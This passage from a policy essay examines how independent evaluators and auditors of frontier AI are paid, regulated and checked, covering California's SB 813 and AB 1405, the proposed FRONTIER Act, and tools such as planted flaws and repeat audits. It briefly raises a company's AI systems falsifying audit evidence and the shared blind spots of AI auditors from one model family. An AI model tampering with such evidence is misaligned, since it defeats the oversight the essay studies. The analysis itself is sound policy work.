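Insurance works less well for catastrophes. If a flaw has a 0.1% chance of causing $100 billion of damage, removing it is worth $100 million to society, but an insurer whose policy pays out at most $1 billion would spend no more than $1 million to remove it. Weil accepts this limit and proposes other measures for extreme risks, including public oversight and a rule that makes all leading developers share the cost of a disaster that one of them causes. He also argues that precautions against ordinary losses, such as better containment during tests, are largely the same ones that would help prevent a catastrophe.

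Developers could also shop around for insurance. The cheapest offer will often come from the insurer most optimistic about the model, and that insurer may profit for several years before claims show that it was wrong. Some insurers are reluctant to take this business and have asked regulators for permission to exclude AI risks from their policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to decide quickly whether to allow this. Weil answers that insurers covered satellites before any record of losses existed and could charge more where they were unsure.

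An insurer has no obvious reason to publish what it finds, and may prefer to keep an expensive assessment from its competitors. Weil would therefore require insurers to disclose their risk assessments and make them liable for false ones. Without the disclosure requirement, his plan could improve the search for flaws but leave the public no better informed.

### What the laws and standards require

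California's governor signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026, CIO Dive reports. One, SB 813, began as a plan to protect certified developers from lawsuits, which a California Senate Judiciary Committee analysis called an "immunity shield". Weil wrote in July that the bill had failed, but the legislature later passed a version without the shield. An audit can now serve as evidence in court but doesn't settle the case.

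*SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) gives a state agency until 1 January 2028 to publish criteria for designating IVOs. The law doesn't require developers to hire an IVO. A developer that does may pay it reasonable market rates but can't make any payment depend on the results. An earlier draft barred IVOs from having any "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company they assess. The final law drops the word "financial", which would have been hard to reconcile with letting the developer pay.

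The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from 2029 only registered auditors may do the audits that state law requires for compliance. They may not audit a company if a financial or business tie would reasonably be expected to impair their judgement, and they may not check their own work. They also can't assign someone to audit a subject she had material responsibility for as an employee of the company in the previous 12 months. Voluntary placements like those at Anthropic and OpenAI probably fall outside the law unless a developer uses them to show compliance.

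An earlier draft also barred auditors from taking a job with the company for 12 months after an audit. The final version bars them only from seeking or accepting one during the audit. Research on rating analysts offers some support for the milder rule, because a long ban would remove one reason to build a good record. But under the final version, an auditor who hopes for a job can still write a lenient report and contact the company once the audit is over.

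AB 1405 relies on complaints for enforcement. The agency may investigate an auditor after receiving a report of misconduct, but the law doesn't provide for routine inspections. It also bars auditing firms from punishing employees who report violations, which is useful because a colleague may be the only person who knows someone skipped the tests.

The FRONTIER Act would go further by making verification compulsory. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an IVO, which could see unredacted records at any time. An IVO that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce. The IVO would also have to prove its independence from the AI industry and disclose its funding sources, although the developer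 would still hire it.

The FRONTIER Act, which is pending in a House committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026), would require a yearly outside audit of smaller developers that had spent at least $1 billion. Neither the developer nor the auditor could have a financial interest in the other. The developer would have to publish a redacted report and send one to federal officials, so findings would be less likely to stay hidden than under AB 1405, which has the auditor report to the company and doesn't require anyone to publish the report. If the bill passes, it will stop states from imposing their own auditing duties on developers for catastrophic risks. The official summary names Illinois' SB 315 among the laws it is meant to override. AB 1405 might survive because it mainly regulates auditors.

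Europe's code of practice makes an exception to its evaluation duty for signatories that can't find qualified assessors. That could reward developers for offering poor terms, since skilled evaluators can turn down work that pays too little. A regulator could ask to see the fee and time the developer offered before accepting that nobody qualified was available.

These rules do little to help officials recognise a qualified evaluator. AB 1405 requires an audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, and SB 813 requires "sufficient technical expertise". The FRONTIER Act would require its yearly auditors to have experience of employing or contracting with specialists in advanced AI safety. As with Herbst's typists, the agencies would probably learn more from a practical test than from a list of credentials.

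Evaluators have written their own standards. AEF-1, which SecureBio followed when it tested Astra, comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group that includes METR, Transluce and SecureBio. According to Brundage and colleagues, the standard covers conflicts of interest and limits on access and publication, and it doesn't allow payment to depend on results. The evaluators' open letter would go further and rule out any other significant business with the developer.

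Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose to grade independence from 0 to 3 instead of treating it as a yes-or-no question. They grade three things separately:

- who controls the auditor, from self-review (0) to appointment and payment by someone other than the company, with enforceable rights of access (3)
- how far the auditor's AI tools share components with the system under audit
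- how hard it would be for the company or its systems to falsify the evidence.

The audit's overall grade is the lowest of its three grades. An evaluator who relies on logs the developer controls gets a 1 for evidence, so her audit can't score higher than 1 however independent she is. This rule is harsh but useful for judging the placements of 2026, where most of the argument has been about money and publication.

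The grade for shared components matters because evaluators now delegate much of their work to AI. Suppose 20% of flaws are invisible to every model in a family, and each model independently misses half of the rest. Three AI auditors from that family would together miss 30% of all flaws, and ten would miss just over 20%. An evaluator who keeps paying for more AI searches therefore gains very little after the first few. A person, or a model from another family, might find some of the flaws that the whole family misses.

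| Law or standard | Rules aimed at honest reporting | Rules that bear on effort |
|---|---|---|
| AB 1405 | No ties that impair judgement; no job talks during the audit | Report must list what the auditor did not assess; auditor keeps records for ten years |
| SB 813 | Pay can't depend on results; no operational or management dependence | State may end a designation for poor records or doubtful competence |
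| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Independence from the AI industry; disclosure of funding | Verifier loses its licence if models it verified fall short |
| AEF-1 (voluntary) | Pay can't depend on results; disclosure of conflicts | Disclosure of scope, access and working conditions |
| Ghanem and Al-Bander's grades | Who appoints and pays the auditor | Statement of what each record covers; error rates where known |

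The rules in the middle column don't raise the chance of finding a flaw, except where an evaluator avoids looking because she doesn't want to report bad news. Those in the right column mostly help someone notice a poor search afterwards. California's two laws don't require minimum hours, planted flaws or repeat audits, and the official summary of the FRONTIER Act doesn't mention any of these.

### Making effort visible

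Hours worked are the easiest thing to publish. Developers already hold logs of evaluators' queries, and a report could give the number of working days, how many attempts people and AI tools each made, and why the team stopped. These details would expose someone like person B, who took the fee and did nothing, but not an evaluator who spent two weeks rewording the same forty requests.

Logs can also discourage evaluators from staying silent about flaws if someone other than the evaluator and the developer keeps a copy. In the earlier example, investigators had a 25% chance of proving that the evaluator knew about the flaw. If records held by a regulator raised that chance to 75%, the loss needed to deter silence about a $2 million client would fall from $40 million to about $13 million. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep their records for ten years, but the auditors hold those records themselves.

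If a report lists what the evaluator did not examine, readers can see where a clean result doesn't apply. AB 1405 requires auditors to report anything within the audit's scope that they did not assess, along with important gaps in their evidence or access. But the first requirement covers only what is in scope, so if a developer and its auditor agree to examine only five kinds of attack, the auditor can leave out a sixth without mentioning it. Brundage and colleagues propose that reports also describe excluded risks and explain why each was excluded.

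Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the same idea to individual pieces of evidence. For every important record, the auditor would note whether the observation finished, what it was drawn from and what they excluded. In their example, a program stops reading a web page when it reaches a size limit. The saved copy can be genuine and carry a valid digital signature, yet cover only the first part of the page. An AI evaluator could similarly state how many of a model's 70,000 messages a person read and how many only an AI tool read.

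A second evaluator can check the first one's results by repeating the tests. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a second auditor with the same access could redo an audit, and they want auditors to record their methods in enough detail to make this possible. Repeating one in five $1 million audits would add an average of $200,000 per audit. California officials told the California Senate Appropriations Committee that an earlier version of the auditor register would cost $5 million to $10 million a year to run (*AB 1405*, 2025). The same amount could pay for at most five to ten repeat audits a year. Money for repeats would be best spent on fixed tests rather than open-ended searches.

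Planting flaws is the most direct way to measure how well an evaluator searches. Suppose a funder hides ten flaws in the systems an evaluator examines over a year. If careful evaluators find each flaw 80% of the time and careless ones 40% of the time, 97% of the careful evaluators will find at least six, compared with 17% of the careless ones. If the funder published the scores, readers could use them to interpret a clean report. The table uses the formula from the first section and assumes a 50% chance of a serious flaw before the evaluation and a 90% chance that the evaluator reports what she finds.

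| Planted flaws found, out of ten | Chance of a real flaw after a clean report |
|---|---|
| 9 | 16% |
| 6 | 32% |
| 3 | 42% |

These figures assume that real flaws are as hard to find as the planted ones. A developer could plant easy flaws to make its evaluator look thorough, so someone else should choose them and test them on other teams first. An evaluator could also score well by reporting anything slightly odd. Ghanem and Al-Bander's protocol deals with this by publishing an auditor's false alarm rate, where someone has measured it, alongside the auditor's ability to detect faults. The same exercise could serve as the practical test for a licence. An agency could then accept a self-taught red-teamer who passed and reject a famous firm that found only two of ten flaws.

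None of these checks measures whether an evaluator would report a real flaw when doing so might lose her a client. She gains nothing by hiding a planted flaw, so a perfect score is weak evidence of her honesty, and the rules on appointment and publication are still necessary.

Checks could also drive away skilled people like person B unless fees rose. SB 813 allows market rates, but an industry fund or regulator that sets a standard fee would have to raise it when the checks begin.
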